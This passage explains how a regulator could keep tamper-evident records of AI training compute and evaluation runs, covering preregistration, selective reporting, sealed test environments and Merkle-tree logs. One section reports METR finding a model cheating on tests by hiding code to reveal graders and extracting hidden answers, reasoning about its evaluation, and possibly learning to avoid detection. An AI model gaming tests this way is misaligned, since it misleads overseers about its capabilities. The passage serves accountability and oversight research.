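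The rules differ most on models that a developer assembles from existing ones. Suppose Larch trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count the total, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide computation, although they know of no evidence that this would become common.

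### How much error to allow

The percentages in the table measure different things. The Commission's 30% covers the whole estimate, partly because developers may have to make it before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% covers only shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring small parts of the model. Under Erben and colleagues' 20%, developers can skip detailed tracking of minor techniques unless the regulator asks for it.

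A wide margin of error does little harm if a model is far from any threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, so an error of a factor of two rarely changes the outcome. But Larch's declared 8.7 × 10^25 is close to 10^26. With a margin of 30%, it could stand for anything from 6.1 × 10^25 to 1.13 × 10^26, so a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 could not tell from the declaration whether Larch had crossed it.

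### What a compute entry should contain

A log entry that contains only "8.7 × 10^25 FLOP" is almost useless to an inspector four years later. Erben and colleagues want developers to keep the details of their clusters, utilisation, training time and model design, together with the method and assumptions behind the estimate. If the regulator is to hold the record, the entry should include these details or commitments to them. Larch's might look like this:

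| Field | Larch's entry | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | 20,000 chips, with a commitment to the list of serial numbers | Compare the list with purchase records and the chips on site |
| Location | Address and operator of the data centre | Visit, or ask the operator for billing and power records |
| Start and end times | 90 days, with the dates of each phase and any long interruptions | Look for other runs that claim the same chips at the same time |
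| Utilisation records | 40%, the number format, the method and a hash of the measurements | Recalculate the hardware estimate |
| Model and data size | Commitments to the parameter and token counts | Recalculate the other estimate |
| Parent models | Links to the entries for any model that Larch distilled, merged or used to generate data | Find computation that the total leaves out |
| Counting rule | Name and version of the rule, with a subtotal for each activity | Work out the total under a different rule |
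| Error range | 30% either way, with the reasons | Judge whether a later correction is within the stated margin |
| Corrections | Links to earlier and later versions | See what changed, when and why |

The list of chips matters because inspectors need to know which chips should be present before they can check for them, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They also describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men of smuggling servers to China and leaving dummies with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on as well as check their serial numbers.

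The subtotals are probably the most useful addition. Larch would list 6.2 × 10^25 for the final run, 2.5 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 for discarded branches, even though the Commission's rule excludes discarded branches. The Commission expects its list of exclusions to change as technology develops. With the subtotals, a regulator can recalculate old entries under a new rule without asking Larch to reconstruct years-old figures.

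Filing an estimate before training would help too. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could disclose a run's expected dates and compute in advance. Erben and colleagues propose separate notices when the developer commits its chips, when training ends and when the model is final. If Larch predicted 1.1 × 10^26 and later declared 9.8 × 10^25, the regulator would know to ask what had changed.

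The Frontier Model Forum would require less. If several variants of a base model exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in each period of, say, six months. This would save a lot of paperwork, but a reader of the log could not tell whether an unreported variant had existed.

Some entries will need correcting even though they were accurate when the developer filed them. Suppose Larch declares 8.7 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and, six months later, merges the discarded branches into an updated model. The computation used to train those branches now counts, and the total becomes 1.07 × 10^26. Larch should file a new entry that links to the old one and explains the merger.

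## What the record of an evaluation run must contain

A developer should file the plan for an evaluation before the run, and the transcripts and scores afterwards. With both, a regulator can check whether the developer ran the planned test and reported all the results, which it can't do from a score alone.

Suppose Larch tests whether its second model can break into computer networks. The test has 40 tasks and the model attempts each one five times, for 200 attempts in total. Under the rules, Larch must add safeguards if the model succeeds in 35% or more of the attempts.

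### The plan filed before the run

Larch first files commitments to the model version, the test set, the harness, the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

The commitment to the model version contains a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), along with any filters or standing instructions. Without it, a developer could test one version and sell another. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that developers have a commercial reason to do this, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like best.

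The commitment to the test set stops Larch from dropping tasks after it sees the results. If the regulator wrote the test, it can file this commitment itself and keep the tasks secret until the run.

The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory and time limits. Its entry should also give the settings for generating text, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The scoring rule covers what counts as a success, which person or program judges it, and how to treat cheating. The regulator knows from the number of attempts how many results to expect.

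*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would add a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For Larch, the statement would give the 35% threshold. A developer gets full credit only if it also reports whether it settled these criteria in advance, either in public or with a credible third party. The regulator holding the log could serve as that third party.

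Researchers have already registered plans for testing models that had not yet been released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the risk that scientists who use language models in their research will try many settings and keep the ones that give the desired answer. After a pilot on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their full protocol on March 25, 2026, with a rule for which future models would count. They then tested six models released after that date and treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test. Registering a plan is easier for a developer, which already has the model it wants to test.

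The weak point is that Larch could rehearse by running the test privately several times, picking the version and settings that give the result it wants, and only then filing a plan. The regulator can make rehearsals less useful by choosing some of the tasks after Larch has committed to the model version.

### What the developer files afterwards

After the run, Larch files a score for every attempt, including failed ones, along with the transcripts or their hashes. Each transcript should give the time of every action, a detail METR's investigators lacked in the Hugging Face case.

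Larch also has to account for aborted attempts. Say it files 188 scores, 60 of them successes, and reports that the other 12 attempts stopped because a server crashed. The success rate is 32% if Larch leaves out the aborted attempts and 30% if it counts them as failures. If all 12 would have succeeded, the rate is 36%, which is above the threshold. An inspector would want to read those 12 transcripts, but wouldn't know they existed if Larch had filed only "32%".

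| Field | When to file it | What a regulator could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Before | A released model that differs from the tested one |
| Test set | Before | Tasks that the developer dropped or replaced after seeing results |
| Harness and settings | Before | A score that moved because the tools, memory or limits changed |
| Scoring rule | Before | A definition of success chosen to suit the result |
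| Number of attempts | Before | Missing results |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Before | A threshold that moved |
| Transcripts with times | After | Cheating, refusals, harness faults and scoring mistakes |
| Score for every attempt | After | An average that doesn't follow from the attempts |
| Aborted attempts, with reasons | After | Attempts that the developer stopped because it disliked the way they were going |

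Public reporting falls far short of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one of a few basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

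Some of this information may exist in places that the collection didn't cover. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also reports that developers differ widely in what they disclose about chemical and biological tests, which suggests that many omissions are matters of habit. Other omissions may be easier to justify, because an example question about a dangerous pathogen could itself be dangerous. A developer could give such material to a regulator in confidence, or file a hash of it.

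### How the scoring rule changed METR's result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

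| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and transcripts are the same. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

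It seems fair to count an attempt as a failure if the model breaks into the marking system, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But it has shown some skill at hacking, and a regulator worried about hacking may not want to score that as zero. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, even though doing so looks neutral.

METR published all three figures and explained them. A developer that preferred a low number could have published only the 11.3 hours. Filing the scoring rule in advance would have prevented it from choosing a rule to suit the result. With the transcripts and a label on each cheating attempt, a regulator could also calculate the other figures itself. Both measures depend on detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under every rule.

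### How the harness changed ARC Prize's result

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between requests and summarised long histories, so Astra didn't have to manage them through its notes. This difference affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

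OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters.

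Both harnesses have legitimate uses. A regulator that wants to know whether Astra is better than Sol should use the same harness for both. One that wants to know what Astra could do for a customer may learn more from the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses those memory features in its own products. But a score quoted without its harness can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 99.9% in a sentence that didn't name the harness. News coverage then widely compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch article made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still an enormous improvement.

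The Provider Adapter also leaves the transcript incomplete. ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that OpenAI's system carries between requests, so an outside tester could not file it. The developer would have to supply that reasoning or file a hash of it.

### The arithmetic of selective reporting

If a model has probability p of passing a test on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is:

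1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97, so a developer that makes five attempts and reports only the best has a 97% chance of reporting a pass for a model that fails half the time. A model that passes only 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one pass in five attempts and an 88% chance in twenty.

For dangerous capabilities, the developer is tempted to report a low score instead. Suppose the true success rate of Larch's model is exactly 35%. A full run of 200 attempts then has a roughly even chance of scoring below the threshold. If Larch does five full runs and files only the lowest, it will almost certainly have a result that lets it avoid the safeguards. Each run could still have accurate transcripts and a correct score.

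The same formula gives a regulator another reason to ask for the number of attempts. A hacker who can try again after each failure cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. A 50% success rate per attempt may understate the danger to a company whose network the hacker can attack five times.

### Evidence that developers select results

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

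Singh and colleagues then tried the tactic. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference was probably luck, and a developer could have published the higher-scoring copy. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers have an interest in the conclusion because they work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and had complained to its organisers about how often their model appeared. But that interest doesn't explain why two copies of the same file got different scores.

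Meta's selection may have gone further. *The Benchmark Trap* (Schaeffer et al., 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Commitments to the model version used on each benchmark would have exposed this immediately, because the hashes would not have matched.

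Not all the evidence points to widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers publicize with their estimated capabilities on other benchmarks. If developers were optimizing for the publicized tests or reporting them selectively, models should look better on those, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the comparison counts a benchmark as publicized if any leading developer has ever reported a score on it. This is a crude way to identify the benchmarks a particular company cared about, so the comparison could easily miss a few flattering results for one model.

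Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once. A regulator could keep a permanent record of every score without publishing them.

### What happened when medicine required registration

Drug trials had the same problem, and medicine has spent more than two decades trying to fix it with public registries. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Researchers use it to describe a trial, including the main outcome they plan to measure.

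Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of treatments for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is about what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data.

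The registry was much worse at getting researchers to file results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report. Of these, 41% had reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

Researchers also departed from their plans, and journals often failed to notice. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the trials' plans. In 58 of the trials, they found enough missing or added outcomes to ask the journal for a correction.

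Somebody would need to do that comparison routinely for an evaluation log. Part of it is easy to automate. If Larch commits to 200 attempts and a filing date, the regulator's software can flag the record as overdue the morning after that date. A person would have to read transcripts to decide whether Larch followed its scoring rule, and the regulator would have to pay for that.

### Running the test inside a sealed part of a computer

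So far the regulator has had to trust Larch's account of which model ran and what score it got. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. This would let the auditor test the model without seeing it or showing the developer the test.

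The procedure has these steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The protected environment starts from a published software image and creates a fresh encryption key. The processor signs an attestation of which image it loaded and which key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with the test program and data.
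4. The environment decrypts everything internally, hashes it and runs the test. The model and test program run in a further sealed compartment so that neither can interfere with the measurements.
5. The test program produces a single overall result. The processor signs a statement that binds this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.
6. The environment publishes the signed statement in a public log. The weights and the test questions stay secret.

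A user can later ask for evidence that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the model in the log. This would catch a developer that tested one version and deployed another, at least for services that run inside such an environment.

The model can be compressed before the test to fit into limited memory. The processor then signs a statement that links the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one.

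Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro system using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI. If scores fell in the same way in a test of dangerous capabilities, the regulator would have a validly signed record that understated the danger.

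The prototype's main cost comes from running on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues report that the protected test costs 2.2 times as much as running the model on an unprotected ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. Their detailed prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the protected test, $2.61 for the unprotected processor and $0.12 for the GPU. These prices confirm the first ratio, but they make the protected test about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 matches the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU.

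Speed is a bigger obstacle for tests of agents. The prototype handled 1.84 tokens per second, so a transcript of a million tokens would take more than six days, while the GPU would need less than an hour and a half. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. However, they noted in 2025 that such protection did not yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

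The design outputs one overall result, whereas a regulator would want a score and a transcript hash for every attempt. The security analysis also assumes nobody blocks communications, so whoever runs the machine might stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log. The regulator would notice only if it knew a test was due, which is another reason to file the number of attempts first.

An earlier pilot by Trask and colleagues (2024) also used protected environments to let a developer and an evaluator keep their secrets from each other. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could run only benchmarks and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which developers often treat as a trade secret. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the parties also had to be online at the same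 time.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the company that made the chip. The developer proves mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced particular outputs, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

Such proofs take far more computation than the test itself. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 prompts would take about 125 hours, and Larch's model is almost 40 times larger. Newer methods may be faster, but in April 2026 *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive.

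The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assume that the developer can see the whole test, so they are a poor fit for secret tests. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are probably more useful for small models, such as a filter that flags dangerous requests, than for the systems that regulators worry about most.

### A regulator that runs the test itself

The simplest alternative is for the regulator to run the test and file the record itself. The regulator would then know how many attempts there were, what the harness did and which results looked bad. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf.

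The regulator would still depend on the developer for access to the model. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers. They cannot confirm which version of the model they are testing, and they have to trust the developer not to record the questions and train the next model on them. For this reason, ARC Prize's organisers test commercial models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and keep a fully private set away from them.

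Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, before its release. The EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an evaluator may only be able to send questions and read the answers, may see some of the model's internal signals, or may have full access, including the ability to retrain the model. An evaluator with the lowest level of access is more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

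Keeping test methods secret from developers can also make evaluations less effective. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer to give evaluators better access and more information instead of showing developers the test. They also suggest using a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' information, if developers would accept one.

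A regulator can combine these methods by requiring complete filings for every important evaluation, repeating a small random sample itself, and using protected environments where either side has secrets it cannot share. The repeats would be especially useful if Larch did not know in advance which tests the regulator would repeat.

### Whether the test was valid

Even a complete record of an honest run does not show whether the test measured the right thing. Larch's 40 tasks may be easier or harder than tasks on real networks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize does not treat Astra's near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

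A model may also have seen the answers during training. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. People had posted a large collection of TikZ animals online, so the drawing was weaker evidence of reasoning than it first seemed. The record of the test would look the same however much the model had copied, so an evaluator would need access to the training data to find out.

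### Whether the model recognised the test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software in cars that detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The emissions controls worked properly in the laboratory but less well on the road, so an accurate record of the test would have been misleading.

An AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment during testing. A regulator that holds the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, can look for such passages. They don't establish that the model would have acted differently elsewhere, and a model may notice a test without writing about it.

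METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR could not settle this with tests before release, and thinks it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

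## How a log makes later changes detectable

A tamper-evident log reduces all its entries to one short hash, and people outside the regulator keep copies of that hash. If anyone later edits or deletes an entry, the log's hash no longer matches those copies.

### Hash chains

The simplest design hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

h_j = H(h_(j−1) ‖ e_j)

Here e_j is entry number j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a string of zeros. Changing entry 3 changes h_3 and every later hash. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* proves that two different logs can share a final hash only if someone has found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

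Hash chains are inconvenient for checking a single entry. Suppose the log has a million entries and an inspector trusts only the final hash. To check entry 3, the inspector has to recompute the chain from there to the end, which takes nearly a million steps. Even if the chain links 32-byte hashes instead of full entries, the inspector needs about 32 megabytes of data. A computer can handle that easily, but to check one of Larch's filings, the inspector has to obtain at least a hash of every other developer's later filings.

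### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give two formulas:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The specification, RFC 9162, describes a public log of website certificates, but the same tree works for any kind of file. The first formula turns each entry into a leaf. The second combines two neighbouring hashes into one, and the log repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains.

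0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that label leaves and nodes. Without them, someone could join two leaf hashes and present the result as an entry, and its hash would match one already in the tree.

Suppose the regulator's log has eight entries. Entry 3 is Larch's declaration of 8.7 × 10^25 operations for its second model. Entry 8 is the correction to 1.07 × 10^26 that Larch filed after merging its discarded branches. Other developers filed the rest. L3 is the leaf for entry 3, N34 combines L3 and L4, and so on:

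```
                     root
                 /          \
           N1234              N5678
          /     \            /     \
       N12       N34      N56       N78
      /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
     L1   L2   L3   L4  L5   L6   L7   L8
```

Now suppose a corrupt official changes entry 3 to 6.7 × 10^25 as a favour to Larch. That figure is below the 10^26 threshold even with a 30% margin of error. Larch signs the new version, so its signature is valid. But L3 changes, which changes N34, then N1234, then the root. N12, the other leaves and the right half of the tree stay the same.

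The official can recompute those four hashes in well under a millisecond and store a tree that matches the false entry. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) acknowledges that, in a Merkle log for AI agents, someone with full control of the machine can alter the stored records and rebuild the tree. The change can be detected only if somebody else has the old root.

### Checking that an entry is in the log

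To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the regulator gives the inspector the entry, its position and three hashes: L4, N12 and N5678. This is the inclusion proof. The inspector then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get N34.
3. Combine N12 with N34 to get N1234.
4. Combine N1234 with N5678, and compare the result with the root.

The entry's position shows which hash goes on the left at each step. If the final result matches the root, the entry must be the one used to compute the root. The inspector does not need to read the other seven entries.

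Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes. The message board in the Hugging Face investigation had about 1.2 million entries, and a proof for a log of that length would contain 21 hashes.

The proof does reveal L4, the hash of somebody else's entry, so sensitive figures still need commitments.

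### Checking that the log has only grown

From time to time the regulator publishes a signed root, a short statement of the root, the number of entries and the time. Suppose an inspector kept the signed root from when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of N1234 and N56. The log now has eight entries, and the inspector wants to know whether the first six are unchanged.

The regulator supplies a consistency proof, here N1234, N56 and N78. The inspector combines N1234 with N56 and checks that the result is the old root. The inspector then combines N56 with N78 to get N5678, combines N1234 with that, and checks that the result is the new root. Both calculations use the same N1234 and N56, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs. If the official had changed entry 3 in the meantime, no value of N1234 would produce both roots.

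Consistency proofs are also short. For a log of n entries, a proof contains at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

Larch's correction passes this check because Larch added it as entry 8 and left entry 3 alone. Anyone who reads the log can see both figures and the order in which they arrived. But the inclusion proof for entry 3 remains valid after the correction, so someone who receives only that entry and its proof cannot tell that Larch later revised the figure. The regulator needs an index that links each entry to its corrections, and inspectors should check the index against the full log.

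The regulator will sometimes have to erase material, such as personal data or details of a dangerous pathogen in a test transcript. It can delete the text and keep the leaf hash, and the rest of the tree will still verify. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for chatbot conversations. When a user deletes one, the system records the deletion and keeps a cryptographic trace of what was there. If the erased entry held a commitment, the regulator should also destroy the secret random number so that nobody can recover the figure by guessing.

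### Split views

The corrupt official altered the log after someone had kept the old root, but a dishonest regulator could maintain two logs from the start. Entry 3 is 8.7 × 10^25 in one and 6.7 × 10^25 in the other. The regulator signs both roots, shows the first to an auditor and the second to a parliamentary committee, and adds later entries to both. The auditor and the committee can check inclusion and consistency proofs for years without finding anything wrong.

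A log keeper can show different versions of the log to different people, which is called a split view. The *tlog checkpoint* specification forbids signing two roots that no consistency proof can connect, but a dishonest keeper can break this rule. Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view could get around their checks, so readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

If the auditor and the committee ever compare their roots, they will find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the regulator, which the regulator cannot plausibly deny. It also cannot quietly merge the two logs, because no later log can be proven consistent with both. To avoid detection, it has to prevent the auditor and the committee from ever comparing roots.

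Engineers call this exchange of roots "gossip". Dishonest readers can stay silent, but they cannot forge the regulator's signature. Gossip therefore works no matter how many readers are dishonest, as long as one honest reader from each audience compares roots with the other, but it is difficult to get people to do this.

An independent timestamping service can help expose later edits by signing each root along with the date it arrived. An official who changes entry 3 in October could not get a March stamp for the new root unless the service were also dishonest. However, a regulator that planned in March to show the auditor and the committee different logs could have had both roots stamped that day. Publishing one root a day in an official gazette would be better, because the auditor and the committee could both look it up and would see the same root.

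### Witnesses

A witness is an independent body that countersigns a root after checking that the log has only grown. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. The log sends the witness its new signed root, the size of the last log the witness countersigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and confirms that the old size matches its own record. If the size is wrong, it refuses and replies with the correct one.
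3. The witness checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the new root must be identical to the old one.
4. The witness saves the new root and only then returns a countersignature with the time.

The witness must compare the sizes and save the new root as one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise two requests could overlap, and the witness might overwrite a root for 110 entries with an earlier one for 100. Its saved root would then no longer cover the last ten entries, and the log's operator could replace them without the witness detecting it.

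A witness needs to store only the latest root of each log, so it can watch many logs with few resources. It does not read the entries, so if Larch files a false figure, honest witnesses will still countersign the root of the log that contains it.

*tlog cosignature* recommends that readers require several countersignatures before they accept a root, as a defence against split views. If there are n witnesses and a root needs k countersignatures, the regulator must get k witnesses to sign each of two conflicting roots for both to be accepted. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness would never sign both roots, so a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

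| Arrangement | Dishonest outsiders needed to hide a split view | Outsiders that can be offline before the log stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Readers exchange roots | None, if the two audiences never compare | Any number |
| One timestamping service | None, if it will stamp both histories | 0 |
| One witness | 1 | 0 |
| Five witnesses, three required | 1 | 2 |
| Five witnesses, four required | 3 | 1 |
| Five witnesses, five required | 5 | 0 |

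A simple majority of witnesses is a poor threshold. If only three of five must sign, one dishonest witness can sign two conflicting versions of the log, each with a different pair of honest witnesses. Requiring four signatures prevents this even if two witnesses are dishonest, and the log can keep working when one is offline. Two dishonest witnesses could still stop the log by refusing to sign, but everyone would notice.

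The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If inspectors and the public use lists with no witnesses in common, the regulator can show each list's witnesses a different history without corrupting any of them. Witnesses that all answer to one ministry may also behave like a single witness, so the choice of witnesses matters as much as the number.

A regulator could also show an inspector an old, genuine root that leaves out the latest entries. The inspector can guard against this by checking the time on the countersignature and rejecting any root whose countersignature is more than, say, a day old. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still leaves open how people who monitor the whole log should obtain countersigned roots.

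The regulator could act as a witness instead of keeping the log. Mih (2026) proposes a format in which the organisation that produces the records also keeps the log, and an outsider checks its signed roots and keeps or countersigns them. This would take little work for the regulator, but it leaves the records with the developer, who can still lose or withhold them.

### What Certificate Transparency has taught

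Certificate Transparency is the largest test of these ideas. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a false one can let an attacker impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to put their certificates in public Merkle logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request.

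*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes a system with hundreds of authorities and tens of millions of new certificates a day. The logs help people find false certificates but don't prevent them. In the best-known case, investigators found unauthorised certificates from the security company Symantec in the logs, and Google later planned for its Chrome browser to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

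When a log accepts a new certificate, it immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The log may then show readers a root that is up to 24 hours old. Laurie and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use a false certificate for up to twice the promised delay, or 48 hours, before anyone could find it in the log.

Browsers check less than the design allows. Treitz found that none of the major browsers verifies that a certificate is in a log. They check only the signed receipts, which are log operators' promises to add the certificate. Privacy is part of the reason, because requesting an inclusion proof from a log reveals which site the user is visiting. Chrome checks a random sample of receipts from users who have agreed to share them with Google. No browser has adopted the second version of the specification or the proposals for browsers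 to exchange signed roots.

Logs have also failed by accident. In 2021, a single flipped bit left DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log with a signed root that did not match its entries. DigiCert could not repair the log without contradicting a root it had already signed, so it had to close the log to new certificates. Browsers limit the effect of such failures by requiring receipts from at least two logs. A regulator should expect to replace its log at some point, and should plan how to link the old log to the new one.

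Requiring two receipts doesn't protect against two colluding logs, because an attacker can choose which two to use from the seven or eight that a browser trusts. Browsers trust almost identical sets of logs, and Treitz argues that Google in effect decides which logs everyone trusts.

Newer designs rely less on browsers and volunteers. Sigsum, a logging project, builds witness countersignatures into the log itself. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, also includes outside services that sign views of a log to vouch that it is operating correctly.

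Some of this would be easier for an AI register, which might receive a few thousand entries a year, so developers and inspectors could check every receipt instead of a sample. But a bank can recognise a certificate it never requested, while nobody outside Larch can tell from the log alone that a compute figure is false.

### What holds when the log keeper is dishonest

Treitz tested several versions of Certificate Transparency with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist. Treitz assumed that the hashes, signatures and Merkle proofs cannot fail, and checked whether honest participants in each version could identify everyone responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent.

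Plain Certificate Transparency detects false certificates if the logs are honest and an honest monitor reads every new entry and knows which certificates are genuine. It fails if a log is dishonest. For example, a certificate authority issues a false certificate, the log signs a receipt for it, and the browser accepts it. The log then omits that entry from what it shows the monitor, so the monitor never sees the false certificate.

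Auditing the receipts solves this problem. The browser sends the certificate and its receipts to the monitor, which can then identify both the false certificate and the log that hid it. This works only if someone audits the certificate. If an attacker uses a false certificate on 100 browsers and each has a 1% chance of auditing it, the chance of detection is about 63%.

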